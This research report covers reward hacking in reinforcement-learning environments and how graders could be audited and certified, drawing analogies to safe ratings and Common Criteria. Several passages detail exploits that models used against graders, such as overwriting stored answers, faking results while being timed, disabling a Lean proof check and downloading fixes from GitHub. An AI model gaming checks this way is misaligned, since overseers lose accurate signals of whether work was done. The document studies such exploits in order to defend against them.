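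Research on reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, had already shown that the amount of optimisation matters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against a proxy reward model and scored the results with a separate "gold-standard" reward model. As training moved the model further from its starting point, the gold score rose, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then fell. Larger models over-optimised about as much as smaller ones, so greater capability does not increase exploitation in every setting.

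*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the safe distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy, so doubling the distance requires squaring the number of comparisons. These formulas may not apply to test suites, which are not reward models, but in both cases a reward that works under light optimisation can fail under heavier optimisation.

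### Hardening with a weaker model

A certifier can attack an environment only with the models it has, while a lab may use that environment to train a stronger one. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra effort by a weaker model can make up for the difference. The weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, hardened graders by attacking and repairing them. Three stronger models then tried to cheat the repaired graders.

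The procedure first separates the grader from the model's workspace. Software runs the reference solution and records which files it changes. From then on, it copies only those files into a fresh container, where the grader runs. Luna then makes up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task, and it may read the grader's source code. If Luna succeeds and a judge model confirms that it cheated, another agent proposes a repair to the grader, the environment or the list of copied files.

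A repair passes only if a reviewer finds no changes that would weaken the tests or alter the task, stored honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent given only the original instructions can solve the task. Luna then attacks the repaired version. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds and usually stops early if all three attempts in a round fail.

The main experiment used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench that had honest solutions available. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made three attempts per task under three conditions. In the first, the attacker had only the task and an instruction to cheat. In the second, it also had descriptions of eight known exploits. In the third, it had the grader's current source code instead of those descriptions. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening.

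| Attacker | No extra information | Known exploits | Grader's source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 40.2 |

Hardening by the weaker model clearly helped against all three stronger models. When asked to do the tasks properly, Opus 5 succeeded in 93.1% of attempts before hardening and 91.2% after, so hardening did little harm to honest work. The recorded model fees were about $1.45 per task.

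The same model beat the same hardened graders in 12.1% of attempts when it couldn't read them and 63.1% when it could. Known exploits are an even less reliable test. Separating the grader from the workspace, before any repairs, cut Opus 5's success with known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%, so an auditor who tried only those exploits would have seen a large improvement. With the source code, however, Opus 5 still succeeded in 96.1% of attempts.

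More rounds of hardening kept lowering Opus 5's success rate, though by less and less. When it had the source code, Opus 5 succeeded in 76.8% of attempts after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Whether Luna could read the graders' code mattered more than how long it worked. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the hardening without showing Luna that code, Opus 5 still succeeded in 91.2% of attempts with the source code at the end.

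They also hardened 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks that probably resembles bulk training data more closely than a benchmark does. Opus 5's success rate on these tasks fell from 90.1% to 35.1% without extra information and from 98.9% to 74.2% with the source code. Both rates after hardening are higher than on Terminal Bench, so results from a well-kept benchmark may overstate how well the method works.

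A model in training usually cannot read the grader, so the informed rates seem too high. But the model also makes thousands of attempts and learns from the reward each time, while an attacker may get only three. The true risk for a lab probably lies between the two rates, and an auditor should report both.

### What a run of failed attacks shows

One task that Zeng and colleagues hardened came from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, and involved speeding up the calculation of an average. The attacker first overwrote the stored correct answers with zeros. After one repair it read the stored answers and returned them, and after the next it altered the program that produced those answers. It then calculated properly while the grader checked correctness but returned zeros while the grader timed it. Finally, it calculated one correct result and reused it,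 which worked because every timed run had the same input. After the fifth repair, three attempts failed and the loop recorded the task as robust.

Three failures are weak evidence. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *s*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *s*)^*n*. The highest success rate still compatible with *n* failures, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

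*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This upper bound is 63% after three failures and about 4.6% after 64. An auditor would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring it down to 0.1%.

Suppose a model finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts. An audit of 64 attempts misses it with probability 0.999^64, or 94%. In 5,000 training rollouts, it appears five times on average, and the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999^5000, or over 99%. A lab that runs 64 rollouts per task in each pass reaches 5,000 after about 78 passes over one task, or after a single pass over 78 tasks if the exploit works equally well on all of them.

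Attempts by one model with one prompt can fairly be treated as independent if each starts fresh, but not if the attacker learns from its earlier failures. The result also depends on whether one exploit would work on every task. If an auditor tries each of 100 tasks three times and always fails, there are 300 failures in total. These limit the success rate of an exploit that would work on all the tasks to about 1%, but if each task would need its own exploit, only three failures count for each task and the bound for any single task is still 63%.

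The bound holds only for the attacker that made the attempts. After hardening, Opus 5 without extra information failed in all 159 of its attempts on 53 KernelBench tasks, so its average success rate there was at most 1.9%, with 95% confidence. When given the graders' source code, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts on the same tasks. Thousands more attempts without the code would have tightened the 1.9% bound, but they would not have shown how often an attacker with the code succeeds.

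In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more out of a limited number of tests by estimating the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether it does. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast rare behaviours across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. An auditor could try to forecast exploits the same way. However, the forecasts are for a finished model answering users, whereas a model in training keeps changing.

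### How training makes a rare exploit common

The GRPO algorithm gives more weight to successes when they are rare. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When 6 of 64 rollouts pass, each passing rollout gets a weight of about +3.1. When only one passes, it gets about +7.9, and each of the others gets about −0.13. So if an exploit produces the only success on a hard task, training pushes the model toward that exploit especially strongly.

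Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) planted exploits in a reward and found that rarer ones took longer to emerge but still did. A small language model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward included hidden credit for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at the start and in half of them after 18 training steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% by step 100, when it was still rising.

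The speed also depended on the visible goal. In a second set of experiments, the planted word took over in 38 training steps when that goal was out of reach and in 77 when the model could keep improving at it. A single word is a very easy exploit, though. The model might never happen on an exploit that takes twenty correct actions in a row, and training would then have nothing to reinforce.

Exploits can also spread to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a deliberately hackable environment and tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of coding problems. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the rate of exploit-like behaviour rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% after it.

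A lab watching the reward would not necessarily notice any of this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed a grader that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of answers it accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that a fraction *p*(1 − *q*) of all answers is correct. If *p* rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 30% to 50%, the reward goes up by a third but correct answers fall from 42% to 40%. In general, correctness falls whenever

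*p* × (growth of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (growth of *p*).

Moya and colleagues identify two causes of growth in *q*. First, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the more those answers contribute to each update, so cheating reinforces itself. Second, whatever distinguishes correct answers from rejected ones may also favour the cheats. For example, learning the required format makes a model better at both honest and dishonest answers.

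A grader that is safe for training one model may make another model less correct if that model already cheats more often. In a simplified simulation, reward and correctness both improved when *q* started at 10%. When it started at 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

The same pattern appeared in a small language model. Its task was to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers made this an extreme case on purpose. The hint made cheating easy, and they had taught the model beforehand to cheat some of the time.

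Moya and colleagues also proved that, without outside information about correctness, no one can tell from even a complete record of training whether accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were right. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust training, 95.2% of answers ended up correct. Even a lab that buys a carefully audited environment should therefore keep checking a sample of rewarded rollouts.

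### Exploits that audits missed

Some of the problems behind the *Avalon-M1* team's 305 mid-training fixes would have been easy to find earlier. Sixteen environments gave substantial credit for a constant or trivial answer. In one, a program for running WebAssembly code could print "error" for every input and earn 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on that result. An auditor can test for this in minutes by submitting a few constant answers, so these problems were missed more because the audit was incomplete than because auditing couldn't find them.

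Other exploits resulted from earlier repairs. After the team removed later fixes from the version history of one set of coding tasks, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. *Avalon-M1* concludes that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", where the policy is the model in training. An audit of the original environment could have missed the download route, because an attacker that can copy the answer from the version history has no reason to look for it online.

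The model in training can also become a better attacker during the run. The technical report on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next (Qwen, 2026) describes environments built from GitHub repositories. The team had applied the standard protections against copying later fixes by removing the links to GitHub and the extra branches and tags. In later stages of training, the model learned to reconnect the repositories to GitHub or download the code by other means. The team could not cut off the network because legitimate solutions needed it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a download tool. A manual inspection of rollouts then found that the exploits had effectively stopped.

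An earlier version of the model, attacking the same environments, might have found nothing. The version that found the flaws did not exist until training was well under way, and a certifier could hardly have gained access to it.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar exploits from early in training. Models retrieved fixes with version-control commands or copied working code from leftover build files, and the team then removed both exploits. These teams' experience shows that ordinary screening misses exploits. Because none of them reports how many attacks it tried before training, it's unclear how many exploits a well-equipped attacker with the graders' source code would have missed.

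### What a deliberate attacker can find

An auditor's attempts should find exploits more often than training rollouts do, although the sampling arithmetic above assumes they don't. In training, a model mostly tries to do the task and comes across exploits by accident. An auditor can tell the attacker to cheat, show it the grader's code and let it try one idea after another. An audit of 64 attempts needs a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt, 75 times the rate in training, to have the same chance as 5,000 rollouts of finding the one-in-1,000 exploit.

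Access to the source code provides some of that advantage. On the original Terminal-Bench graders, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 23.2% to 83.3%. It can also reveal exploits that blind attacks miss. Rajan attacked 62 tasks from the newer Terminal-Bench 4.1, once without the tests and once with them. He found exploits on two tasks, both only after the attacker had read the tests. One of these tasks was to prove a theorem in the proof checker Lean, and the attacker wrote a command that switched off the final check.

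Attackers also find more exploits when they look for them deliberately. On DeepSWE, Rajan's deliberate attacks found exploits on 9 of 112 tasks with two attempts per task, or about 4 per 100 attempts. Among passing patches from models that were just doing the tasks, 0.9 per 100 were confirmed wrong. The two counts used different standards of proof, so the ratio between them is only approximate. The ratio is also well below 75, although the advantage may be larger for exploits that models rarely find by accident.

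A strong, informed attacker also needs fewer attempts. Given the source code of the hardened Terminal Bench graders, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. If every task had been equally easy to exploit, three attempts at each would have broken 95% of the tasks. They broke 71.6%, and about 88% of attempts on those tasks succeeded. Most tasks were either very easy for this attacker or too hard for it, and one or two attempts were usually enough to tell which. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on a better model and fuller information before spending it on repetition. Some repetition is still worthwhile, because single runs of Sonnet 5.5 missed some exploitable tasks.

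Even when an attacker deliberately searches for exploits, the audit result still depends on which attacker is used. Luna had the source code, up to 15 rounds and a clear instruction to cheat, yet Opus 5 found exploits on 73 of the 102 tasks that Luna had hardened. An audit result remains true of the attacker that produced it, but it is of little use to a lab that is about to train a stronger model. An auditor can afford to attack an environment again whenever a stronger model appears. The model fees for three attacker runs on Rajan's 49 tasks came to $10.18, or about 21 cents per task, a tiny fraction of what a lab usually pays for a task.

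## Testing laboratories and how a certificate can state resistance to attack

Buyers rely on certificates for safes even though a thief with enough time and the right tools can open any safe. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that safes differ in how long an attack takes, what resources it requires and what evidence it leaves. A safe's certificate therefore names an attack that the safe withstood. A certifier of training environments could likewise report how often a given attacker cheats a grader, though it cannot promise that no attacker ever will.

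### Minutes, tools and sides

The American testing company UL rates safes under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), usually called UL 687. Each class name gives the attack tools, the number of minutes and the parts of the safe attacked, as in these four of the standard's ten classes.

| Class | Tools | Minutes | Parts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand and power tools | 15 | Door and front face |
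| TRTL-30 | The same, plus cutting torches | 30 | Door and front face |
| TL-30X6 | Hand and power tools | 30 | Door and whole body |
| TXTL-60X6 | The same, plus torches and explosives | 60 | Door and whole body |

According to *Burglary Rating Classification*, a guide from the retailer Security Safe Store, a TL-15 or TL-30 safe fails if the testers open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face.

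A certificate can state resistance to attack as the number of minutes a product holds out. *Modular Vault Systems* (1990), a specification from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, requires a vault to hold out for 15 minutes. The test conditions favour the attackers, who study the design and plan their attack beforehand and may try as many methods as they like. The 15 minutes are working time, which includes changing or repairing a tool but excludes rest and safety precautions.

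Test conditions this generous to the attacker make the ratings look weak. Blaze notes that a government container rated at zero minutes against force may still take an hour or longer to open in the field. A buyer of training environments would likewise have to allow that a rating may understate resistance if the attacker in the test could read the grader's source code.

A good label also names the attacks it does not cover. GSA's *Class 6 Filing Cabinets* lists 30 man-minutes of protection against covert entry, which leaves traces that only an expert would notice, and 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry, which leaves none. It also lists "No forced entry requirements," so the rating covers a spy who wants to go unnoticed but not someone who breaks the cabinet open with a crowbar.

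Buyers can then choose a class based on how much they could lose. The US military's DoD Lock Program, in its *Handy Matrix for Material Storage Requirements*, accepts a TL-15 safe for cash between $7,500 and $50,000 but requires a TL-30 safe or a vault for larger amounts. A lab could likewise require a better result for an environment in its main training run than for one in a small experiment.

### Attack potential in computer security

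Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, rates attacks by their "attack potential". Evaluators follow *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) and score each attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach the product, and equipment it requires, giving more points to more demanding attacks.

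A comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, shows the range of points for each factor. Points for time range from 1, for an attack that takes less than a week, to 19, for one that takes more than six months. An attack can also score up to 8 points for expertise, 11 for knowledge and 10 for opportunity. Before opportunity and equipment are counted, an attack that takes a layman more than six months using public information scores 19, and one that several experts with critical design information finish within a week scores 20 (1 + 8 + 11).

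These attacks have almost the same total, but their importance to a lab would be very different. A model in training resembles the patient layman, because it makes thousands of attempts without seeing the grader's code. A certificate for a training environment should therefore list each part of the attack budget separately instead of adding them up.

Smartcard evaluators score finding an attack separately from carrying it out. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) covers attacks whose scripts have been published online, but still adds the two scores. In training, each success makes the model more likely to repeat an exploit, so carrying out a known one takes almost no effort, and only the difficulty of finding it protects the lab.

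Common Criteria has five levels of attack potential: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. Each evaluation tests resistance only up to a chosen level. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, explains that an evaluation against Basic attackers doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The evaluator has to report remaining weaknesses only at the next level up, Enhanced-Basic. If the report mentions no weaknesses at the Moderate level, the most likely reason is that the evaluator didn't look for them.

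### Certified terminals and a paperclip

A certificate's claim of resistance to attack can be precise and still false. Visa approved a card-payment terminal if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if inserting a PIN-stealing bug would trigger detection, take more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) tested two approved models widely used in the UK, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 each.

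The Ingenico terminal had a compartment at the back for optional cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment wall and onto the line that carried data between the customer's card and the terminal. On the Dione terminal, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. The line carried the PIN and enough detail to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card, all unencrypted. Attaching the tap took minutes with practice, and the recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds. The team repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC without setting off the tamper detection.

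Neither terminal met any of the four conditions, so the approvals were wrong, not just limited in scope. Drimer and colleagues blame a design and evaluation process that considered individual parts but not how they worked together. The terminals protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well but left the card's data line exposed. An industry insider who had worked on a closely related product confirmed that its individual modules met or exceeded best practice. However, their designers had no guidance on how each module fitted into the system's overall security.

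The exposed line was dangerous partly because of choices made outside the terminal. UK banks had issued cheaper cards that could not encrypt the PIN, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million cards, and some cash machines still accepted magnetic strips. An evaluator who checked the terminal's sensors one by one could easily miss that a single wire carried all the data a thief needed.

A training environment can fail because of how a lab runs it. For example, the vendor may hide the reference solution, but the lab's training software may let the model download it. The certifier should therefore attack the environment as a lab would run it, and state on the certificate the network access and permissions under which the result holds.

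Drimer and colleagues also suspect that the requirement was impossible to meet. They describe a thin circuit board that a thief could slip into the card slot, although they had not built one, and doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could resist it. If no product can meet a requirement, a laboratory has to either fail every product or overlook something. It can avoid that choice by reporting a measured rate of exploits instead.

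The wording of the approval was also confusing, because the Ingenico terminal was "Common Criteria Evaluated" but not "Common Criteria Certified". Certification would have required a public report and oversight by a government body. Instead, APACS, the UK banks' trade association, approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson also report in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that APACS would not revoke the approval after seeing the attack. Manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories, so they had a reason to pick a lenient one. A certifier of training environments would need a public register of valid certificates and a rule for withdrawing them.

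### A certificate for one environment

The certificate below is an illustration with invented figures. It covers an environment with 2,000 bug-repair tasks like the one in the date library.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 3.2, with a fingerprint of the container, instructions, graders and reference solutions |
| Conditions | No internet access; the grader runs in a separate container from the model |
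| Attacker | Model A, the strongest publicly available model on 1 December 2026, with instructions to cheat |
| Attack budget | 300 tasks drawn at random; 10 attempts per task with the grader hidden and 10 with it visible; one hour per attempt |
| Definition of an exploit | The attempt earns the reward but breaks a stated requirement, as shown by running the code |
| Result, grader hidden | Exploits on 3 tasks (1.0%, upper bound 2.6%) |
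| Result, grader visible | Exploits on 12 tasks (4.0%, upper bound 6.4%) |
| Widest exploit | One method worked on 5 tasks |
| Honest solutions | All 2,000 reference solutions passed; 57 of 60 other correct solutions passed (95%, lower bound 87.6%) |
| Not examined | How realistic the tasks are; behaviour under heavy load |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or when a stronger model appears, if sooner |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files. If the vendor changes any file, the code changes, so a lab can check in seconds that it received the version the certifier examined.

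The bounds hold at 95% confidence. They apply to the share of all 2,000 tasks that Model A would break with the same budget, and they account for the certifier having attacked only 300. If the attacker had broken none of those 300, the upper bound would still have been 1.0%.

For the 60 other solutions, engineers who had not seen the reference solutions wrote their own, and reviewers confirmed that these were correct.

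"When a stronger model appears" needs a definition, or the vendor and the certifier will argue over each new release. The certifier could keep a private set of tasks with weak graders and run every major new model on it. If a model broke clearly more of those tasks than Model A did, certificates based on Model A would lapse until the certifier repeated the attack.

### Whether the certificate would age too quickly

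Blaze warns that ratings for safes serve as approximate lower bounds only if tools and techniques don't improve after the test, and calls that assumption "perhaps tenuous" even for safes. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2016) describes how a hacker known as Plore worked out the keycodes of electronic locks that UL had rated as high-security, by measuring the power consumption of one lock and the timing of another. The assumption that tools don't improve fails for AI models, since a newer model can break more than twice as many tasks as an older one.

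Certifiers usually deal with new attacks by repeating their tests. GSA reserves the right to keep testing approved vaults, and if anyone finds a way to break into one, GSA removes it from the list of approved products. The manufacturer pays for the retest. For Common Criteria evaluations, the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks evaluators in *Scheme Note 22* (2022) to search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days have passed before the final report.

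Repeating the attack is also cheap, since 20 runs on each of 300 tasks would cost about $415 at the model fees in Rajan's audit. Checking the exploits takes more work, but the certifier doesn't have to repeat the honest solutions as long as the fingerprint stays the same.

An environment also needs protection for a shorter time than a safe does. A bank may use a safe for decades, whereas a lab may retire a task once its model solves it on most attempts. A certificate that lasts six months could cover the whole period in which a lab buys and trains on an environment.

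Withdrawing a certificate does not remove an exploit that a model has already learned, so the certifier should also tell earlier buyers which tasks the new attacker broke and how. Buyers can then search their stored rollouts for the same exploit and decide whether to retrain.

The objection is strongest for a lab whose unreleased model is better than any the certifier can use. For that lab, the certificate is already out of date when the lab buys it. It still documents the honest solutions and the weaknesses that a less capable attacker found, but the lab would have to run the attack again with its own model. GSA similarly requires vaults to meet a UL standard first, but under the specification, UL testing "shall not constitute final approval."

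### Whether vendors would prepare for the test

How much a vendor can exploit knowledge of the test depends on what the certifier publishes. If the published protocol is a list of known exploits, a vendor can pass by blocking each one and leaving others open. An attacker that can read the grader can then still cheat it easily, as in the hardening experiments of Zeng and colleagues.

If the protocol instead sets a budget and lets the attacker choose the method, preparing for the test is much closer to repairing the grader. GSA publishes the time limit and the weight of the tools for its vault test but does not restrict the methods. A vendor facing such a test has to fix any weakness a capable attacker might find, which is what the lab wants.

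Even then, a vendor could harden its tasks against Model A in particular. The certifier can reduce this problem by adding a second attacker model that it names only after the test.

It should also draw new tasks each time. In the illustration, the certifier found exploits on 12 of 300 tasks. If the vendor repaired only those 12, about 68 of the other 1,700 tasks (4%) would probably still be exploitable. A retest on the same 300 tasks would miss them, but a new sample would show that the exploit rate had barely fallen.

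Surprise tests guard against a vendor who submits a carefully finished version and then delivers something worse. GSA inspectors may take samples from a vault maker's regular production at a time that suits the government, and the maker may not change an approved design without permission. A fingerprint gives environments much of the same protection. But teams often repair environments during training, as the *Avalon-M1* team did, and every repair produces an uncertified version. For small repairs, the certifier could rerun all the stored exploits and honest solutions, try new attacks on the changed tasks, and issue an amendment.

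GSA also keeps some of its attack methods secret. The specification allows it to use techniques that are "privileged to the Government", and the manufacturer may not watch the forced-entry test. If a vault fails, the manufacturer may examine it, and GSA may explain the failure as far as security allows.

Attack methods that the certifier keeps secret are harder to prepare for, but a vendor can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, and explaining the weakness reveals the method. Buyers also can't judge an attack they know nothing about, and the payment-terminal case shows how secrecy can hide a bad evaluation. A reasonable compromise is to publish the budget, the definition of an exploit and all the results, while keeping the attack prompts and scripts private until the certifier replaces them. Replacing them takes continuous effort. A presentation on smartcard evaluation at CARDIS (2012),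 a research conference, describes deciding which attacks to try as among the evaluators' most important work.

Drimer and colleagues also propose rewarding outsiders who find vulnerabilities in certified products on which the public has to rely. Each vulnerability would earn $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the level of the evaluation. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay the rewards, so they would lose money when a laboratory was careless. Rewards could also work for training environments, but only if outsiders had access to the environments, and most are private.

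A published exploit rate or a scale of grades would reward vendors for improving beyond a pass mark. With a pass mark of 5%, a vendor whose exploit rate is 4.9% gains nothing from further repairs. The certifier also has to specify whether a pass mark applies to the measured rate or to its upper bound. The illustrated environment would pass a 5% limit on its measured rate of 4.0% but fail on its upper bound of 6.4%. Certifiers such as UL typically keep exact results confidential, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) note in *Coarse Grades*, partly because makers of products that barely pass might otherwise not apply. Vendors can prepare for a graded test as easily as for a pass-fail one, so a graded test would still need fresh tasks and an unannounced attacker.

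## What a certifier chooses to reveal, and who should commission it

A certifier that has measured an environment's exploit rate still has to decide how much of the result to publish. It announces a disclosure rule, which determines what it tells buyers based on what it finds. A lab would presumably want every detail, but a certifier funded by fees can sometimes earn more by publishing less, even if everything it publishes is true. How much more depends largely on what vendors know about their own products and whether they can improve them.

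### An almost empty certificate

Suppose the tasks on the market are worth between $0 and $2,000 each to a lab, spread evenly over that range. Each vendor knows what its own tasks are worth, while labs know only the range. Labs compete for tasks, so a task sells for whatever they expect it to be worth. Without a certifier, every task sells for the average, $1,000.

Now suppose a single certifier can measure each task's worth exactly and at no cost, but it certifies every task worth more than nothing and publishes no further detail. It charges $999 per task. If all vendors with such tasks buy the certificate, certified tasks are worth $1,000 on average and sell for that price. Labs presume, correctly, that uncertified tasks are worthless, because only worthless tasks lack a certificate. A vendor therefore keeps $1 per task if it buys the certificate and gets nothing if it doesn't, so even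 the vendor of a $5 task pays. The vendors would all be better off if they refused together, but a vendor that refuses alone earns nothing.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. In such a market, the certifier captures almost all of the value, and labs know hardly more than before.

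Raising the standard would cost the certifier money. Suppose it certifies only tasks worth at least *t*. Certified tasks then sell for their average worth, (2,000 + *t*)/2, and uncertified tasks sell for theirs, *t*/2. A vendor will pay at most the difference, which is $1,000 whatever the standard. But only a share 1 − *t*/2,000 of tasks qualify, so the certifier's revenue per task on the market is

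1,000 × (1 − *t*/2,000) = 1,000 − *t*/2.

A standard of $1,000 would cut the revenue to $500 per task on the market. Publishing the exact worth of every certified task for a flat fee would bring in at most $250, because at the best such fee, $500, only vendors of tasks worth more than $1,000 would buy.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) explains that in Lizzeri's model, sellers know their quality perfectly, buyers can see who took the test, and a seller that takes it cannot hide the result. Quality is also fixed before the certifier arrives, and every task would have sold without certification, so certification only moves money from vendors to the certifier. Information is worth more than that to a lab, which can avoid training on tasks it knows are bad.

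The flat fee also affects how much a certifier reveals. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) proves that a certifier free to vary its fee with the result can publish everything and earn just as much. In the example, it would charge each vendor $1 less than the task's certified worth, so the fee would again average about $999. However, a fee that rises with the grade gives the certifier a reason to inflate grades, and after the 2008 financial crisis reformers proposed flat fees for credit ratings. Flat fees are meant to keep certifiers honest, but they can also make certificates vaguer.

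Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, and the example suggests why. If a rival offered to publish each task's exact worth for $100, every vendor whose tasks are worth more than $101 would gain by switching, because vendors keep only $1 under the old certificate. The old certifier would be left with tasks worth about $50 on average, and nobody would pay $999 to certify one.

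It is unclear whether the market for certifying environments could support several certifiers. In car-parts testing, expensive equipment tends to leave room for only one. Certifying environments requires little equipment beyond access to strong models, so a rival could enter more easily, but it would still have to earn labs' trust.

### When quality depends on effort

When vendors choose how careful to be, a certificate that reveals almost nothing gives them no reason to pay for care, because careless work earns the same certificate as careful work. Labs will then expect poor tasks and offer little for them, so the certifier can collect little. A certifier that wants revenue must therefore reveal enough to make care worthwhile for vendors.

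In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) added this choice to Lizzeri's model and found that a certifier raises quality, but by less than if buyers could see it for themselves. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) has a simple version, its benchmark without bribery, that can be worked through with numbers.

Suppose a good task is worth *v* = $2,000 to a lab and a bad one is worth nothing. The vendor chooses the probability *e* that its task turns out good, and this care costs 1,000*e*² dollars. If labs could see quality, the vendor's expected profit would be

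2,000*e* − 1,000*e*²,

which is highest at *e* = 1. The vendor would spend $1,000 to make sure the task was good and keep the other $1,000.

If labs cannot see quality and there is no certifier, the vendor gets the same price however careful it is. Care then only adds to its costs, so it chooses *e* = 0. Labs foresee this and pay nothing.

Now an honest certifier offers to reveal whether a task is good, for a fee *f*. The vendor learns how its task turned out and pays the fee only if it is good. Its expected profit is

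*e*(2,000 − *f*) − 1,000*e*²,

and its best choice is *e* = 1 − *f*/2,000. The certifier expects to earn *f* × *e*, which is highest at *f* = $1,000. The vendor then chooses *e* = 1/2.

| | Chance of a good task | Vendor's profit | Certifier's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Certifier charging $1,000 | 1/2 | $250 | $500 | $750 |
| Quality visible to labs | 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

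Certification creates most of the possible value here, but half the tasks are still bad. The vendor pays the whole cost of extra care but receives only half the price of a good task, so it takes too little care. The monopoly fee causes this problem, not certification itself. At a fee of $100, the chance of a good task would be 95%, and the total value would be only $2.50 short of $1,000, before the cost of the audit. Attacking a task costs little in model fees, so competition could push the certifier's fee far below $1,000, even with the cost of paying people to check the results.

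A powerful buyer weakens the vendor's incentive further. In Pollrich and Wagner's model, buyers bid against each other until the price equals the task's full value. If a lab with few rivals paid only $1,000 for a task worth $2,000, the vendor would choose *e* = 1/2 even with free certification. A monopoly certifier would then charge $500, and *e* would drop to 1/4. Since most vendors have at most three customers, buyer power may matter as much as the certifier's fee.

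Pollrich and Wagner proved that when the vendor's effort matters, no disclosure rule earns the certifier more than full disclosure. This is because the gap between the rewards for good and bad tasks motivates the vendor, and full disclosure lets the certifier set that gap exactly through its fee.

But a certifier can earn just as much with some vaguer rules. Suppose it charges every vendor $500 and awards two grades. Good tasks get an A two thirds of the time and a B otherwise, while bad tasks always get a B. If half the tasks are good, a quarter of the B tasks are good, so a B task sells for $500 and an A task for $2,000. After the fee, a good task earns its vendor $1,000 on average and a bad one earns nothing, as under full disclosure. The vendor therefore takes the same care, and the certifier again earns $500 per task.

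Albano and Lizzeri found the same range of equally profitable policies in a richer model, where quality can take many values and some sellers produce it more cheaply than others. McClure (2015) describes two of these policies in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, a set of lecture slides on their paper. The certifier can disclose everything and charge a fee that rises with quality, though by less than quality does. Or it can charge a flat fee and reveal the result only some of the time, more often for better products.

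In these models, a buyer that unknowingly gets a bad product has at least paid a lower price for it. A lab that buys a flawed environment may lose much more than the price if the model it trains learns an exploit. Labs therefore have good reason to insist on full results, and a certifier that would earn the same whether or not it disclosed them has little reason to refuse.

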